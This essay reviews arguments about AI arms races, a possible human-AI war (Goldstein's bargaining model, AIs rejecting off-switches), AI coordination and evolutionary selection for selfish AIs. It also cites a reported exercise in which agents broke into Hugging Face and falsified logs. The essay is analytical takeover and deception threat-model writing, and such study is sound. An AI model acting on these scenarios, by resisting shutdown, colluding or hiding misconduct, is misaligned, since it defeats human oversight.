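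Suppose he is right and the risk of takeover is 95% whoever wins. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.3 and a *v* of 0, rushing would be worth about 0.04 and letting the rival win slightly less, so neither policy is much use. As one of Tegmark's readers pointed out, only an agreement would work, since staying out of the race doesn't stop anyone else. Tegmark wants countries to adopt safety standards that allow controllable "tool AI" and keep anything more general off the market until its makers can show that they control it. He expects governments to do this out of self-interest, as they do with medicines and aircraft. Once America and China had such standards, they could press everyone else to follow.

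He also argues that no company is hiding a good method for controlling superhuman AI. A company that had one would want its rivals to have it too, because losing the race to a rival whose AI was under control would be better for the company than a takeover by unaligned machines. This argument assumes that companies fear a machine takeover more than defeat by a competitor. Most presumably do, though a company that expected to win might still keep its method secret for a while.

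Some of Tegmark's opponents accept that AI could take over. Another of his readers thought the real disagreement was about whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50% to 75%, well above his estimate for AI catastrophe. Someone who believed that would take large risks to stop the wrong humans from winning. Because the winner of the race would gain control, supporters of the entente also need to explain which people in the democracies would hold it and how others could remove them.

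Ferguson draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear race. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962 but later limited their arsenals, and he argues for a similar détente over AI. The comparison is weak, though, if the danger comes from building an AI that nobody can control. Each superpower could deter the other from firing its missiles by keeping missiles of its own, but building a second uncontrollable AI would not provide that kind of deterrence.

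### Humans and AIs as enemies

When builders race to develop AI, the AI is the prize, or perhaps an accidental result. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers what would happen if AIs became one of the competing sides, with human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

He begins with a reason for optimism, which is that wars destroy things, so both sides can usually do better by making a deal. Suppose humans and AIs are contesting resources worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 0.4. This is the *bargaining model* of war, and its supporters explain actual wars by looking for what prevented a deal.

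Goldstein thinks several obstacles to bargaining would be unusually serious between humans and AIs. One is disagreement about who would win a war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and humans put their chances of winning at 80% while AIs put theirs at 70%, fighting seems to be worth 0.64 of the total to humans and 0.56 to AIs. These add up to 1.2, so no division of the total would satisfy both. Such disagreement is likely because no one has fought a war like this before and benchmark scores are a poor guide to fighting ability. Some people may also never think of bargaining with AIs because they assume AIs can only be docile servants.

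Another obstacle is that AIs are likely to grow stronger. Suppose they have a 20% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance in ten years, and that whoever wins today keeps the spoils in both periods. For humans, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in each period, or 1.28 in total. If they make peace, the AIs could let them have everything today, which is worth 1. But in ten years the AIs will be able to leave humans with only what a war would then be worth to them, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Peace is worth only 1.16 in total, so humans do better to attack now. The AIs might sincerely promise to be generous later, but humans would have no way to enforce that promise.

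Some concessions would make this worse because they would change how much power AIs have in the next round of bargaining. AIs would gain power if humans let them improve themselves, and lose it if they accepted an off-switch. Goldstein doesn't see an obvious compromise on either issue.

A war between humans and AIs might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AIs might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might be inside human territory. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and trading with AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that they and humans would have a border to respect, and bringing them into democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other.

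#### Why the old don't attack the young

Power shifts from old people to young people more completely than it usually does between countries, and everyone can see it coming. Goldstein's reasoning therefore implies that the old should consider a preventive war. The bargaining model can help explain why they don't. The shift is gradual, so both sides have time to keep adjusting the deal. Most of the old will die before the young have all the power, and few of them want to attack a group that includes their own children.

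Hanson would like us to see AIs as heirs in this way too, and people who did would be less inclined to strike first. But an AI's power could grow in sudden jumps, which Goldstein thinks make war more likely. Calling AIs our descendants wouldn't make that growth more gradual.

### Would AIs be on the same side?

The war analogy assumes that humans form one side and AIs the other. A reader commenting on the essay in which Carlsmith discusses Hanson takes Hanson to deny this. Clever people could in principle get together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might not think of themselves as a side either. An AI planning a takeover would have to recruit others, any of which might report it. An AI that humans had trained to catch deception would have no obvious reason to join the plot just because the plotters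 were also AIs.

If that is right, future conflicts may set some humans and their AIs against other humans and theirs. This would be an ordinary human rivalry with new weapons, at least while the AIs remained loyal. Another reader replied that the argument assumes many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, the AIs might not act together, but the result for us could be much the same as if they had. For example, the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish even though Cortés's men fought among themselves and relied on thousands of local allies.

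The analogy with clever people is also weakest for copies of a single model, which may have identical goals and predict one another easily. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. That is some evidence that many AIs can misbehave together, but it doesn't show that they would side with a Chinese model against humanity.

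Goldstein accepts that AIs might be poorly coordinated, but says they could still fight something like a guerrilla war inside human countries. He wants to keep them divided, for example by building them in very different ways or giving them strong ties to existing states. Those ties would make AIs less likely to unite against humans, but could make the race between countries more dangerous, because each country would have a loyal army of AIs.

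The war analogy no longer applies if AIs become much stronger than humans. Goldstein restricts it to AIs of roughly human power, since much stronger AIs would have no more reason to bargain with us than people have to bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. A population can also be displaced without a war. Ferguson, drawing on the historian Matthew Lowenstein, gives the example of American farm horses, whose numbers fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974 because engines had made most of them useless. Their decline is closer to gradual disempowerment than to conquest.

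### The evolutionary arms race

Farmers' choices decided whether horses or tractors became more common, even though the two weren't deliberately competing. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects companies and armies to shape AI in a similar way, by keeping and copying the systems that serve them best. He argues that these systems will often be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

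Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also cheat when it won't get caught. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. An AI that a whole business depends on is also hard to switch off, so it will tend to last longer than one people can easily do without. Both traits can spread even if nobody wants AIs to have them.

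This competition could move fast. Suppose one AI in a million has a trait that lets it leave 10% more copies per generation than the others. Its descendants would outnumber the rest after about 145 generations, which is less than three years if a generation takes a week. A human trait with the same advantage would need about 3,600 years, with generations of 25 years.

Evolution has also produced much kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes would make AIs kind to us. Animals often help those that can return the favour, but humans might eventually have little to offer AIs. Animals also help relatives. Biologists expect selection to favour this when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, is greater than the helper's loss. Relatedness is a half for human siblings, so the benefit has to be more than twice the loss. Relatedness would be 1 between exact copies of an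 AI, but Hendrycks puts it close to zero between AIs and humans. He points out that we are much more closely related to cows, which we don't treat well.

AIs may be related to us through culture, as Hanson would say, but that relatedness satisfies the rule only if helping us makes more copies of whatever causes the AI to be helpful. An AI that has read Shakespeare gains no extra copies of itself by protecting people who have also read him.

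Hendrycks objects to welcoming AIs as our heirs, on grounds that don't depend on favouring humans. Evolutionary arms races produced claws, shells and toxins, and caused a great deal of suffering without necessarily making the competing species better off. The same could happen to AIs. Even if they would all do better by cooperating, selfish ones could exploit the rest and multiply. This might leave AIs in permanent conflict, which would be as bad for them as for us. Hendrycks adds that someone who wants AIs to settle the universe would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay, which is trivial compared with the risk of ruining the project.

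#### Selection among human descendants

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applies the same reasoning to human descendants. He imagines uploaded humans who compete for work and can copy themselves. To keep up, they replace parts of their minds with more efficient standard modules, until none of them is conscious. In another scenario, they remain conscious but do nothing except work. Music, jokes and love may have helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but they may not stay useful, and beings who give them up might outcompete those who don't.

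Choosing human descendants over AI isn't enough to avoid a future shaped by ruthless competition. Ordinary humans are partly protected because they reproduce slowly and still need one another, but uploads who could copy themselves might have neither protection.

The evolutionary analogy doesn't settle who "we" are, since it would count a human lineage as a winner even if that lineage spread by abandoning everything we value. Hendrycks uses the analogy to forecast which AIs will spread, not to judge which deserve to. His forecast is weakened by the fact that people choose which AIs to copy. Customers avoid products that cheat them, and courts can punish a company whose AI breaks the law. Hendrycks replies that buyers can reward an AI only for *seeming* honest and useful. He is right, but how much this matters depends on how well people can check whether an AI really is honest and useful, and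 on whether competition leaves them time to do so.

Hendrycks proposes several remedies, including better incentives, something like a conscience inside each AI, regulators, and coalitions of cooperative AIs that restrain selfish ones. The last remedy is possible only if AIs don't all side against humans. Bostrom thinks that in some circumstances only worldwide coordination would work, perhaps through a *singleton*, his term for a single top authority with no serious competitors.

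Winning the race between builders might be one way to become a singleton. Someone who fears evolutionary competition most might therefore welcome a winner, while someone who fears tyranny would dread one. A treaty between the leading countries could restrain competition without handing everything to one of them, but it would have to limit what each side builds. No agreement between the United States and China had done that by the end of November 2026.
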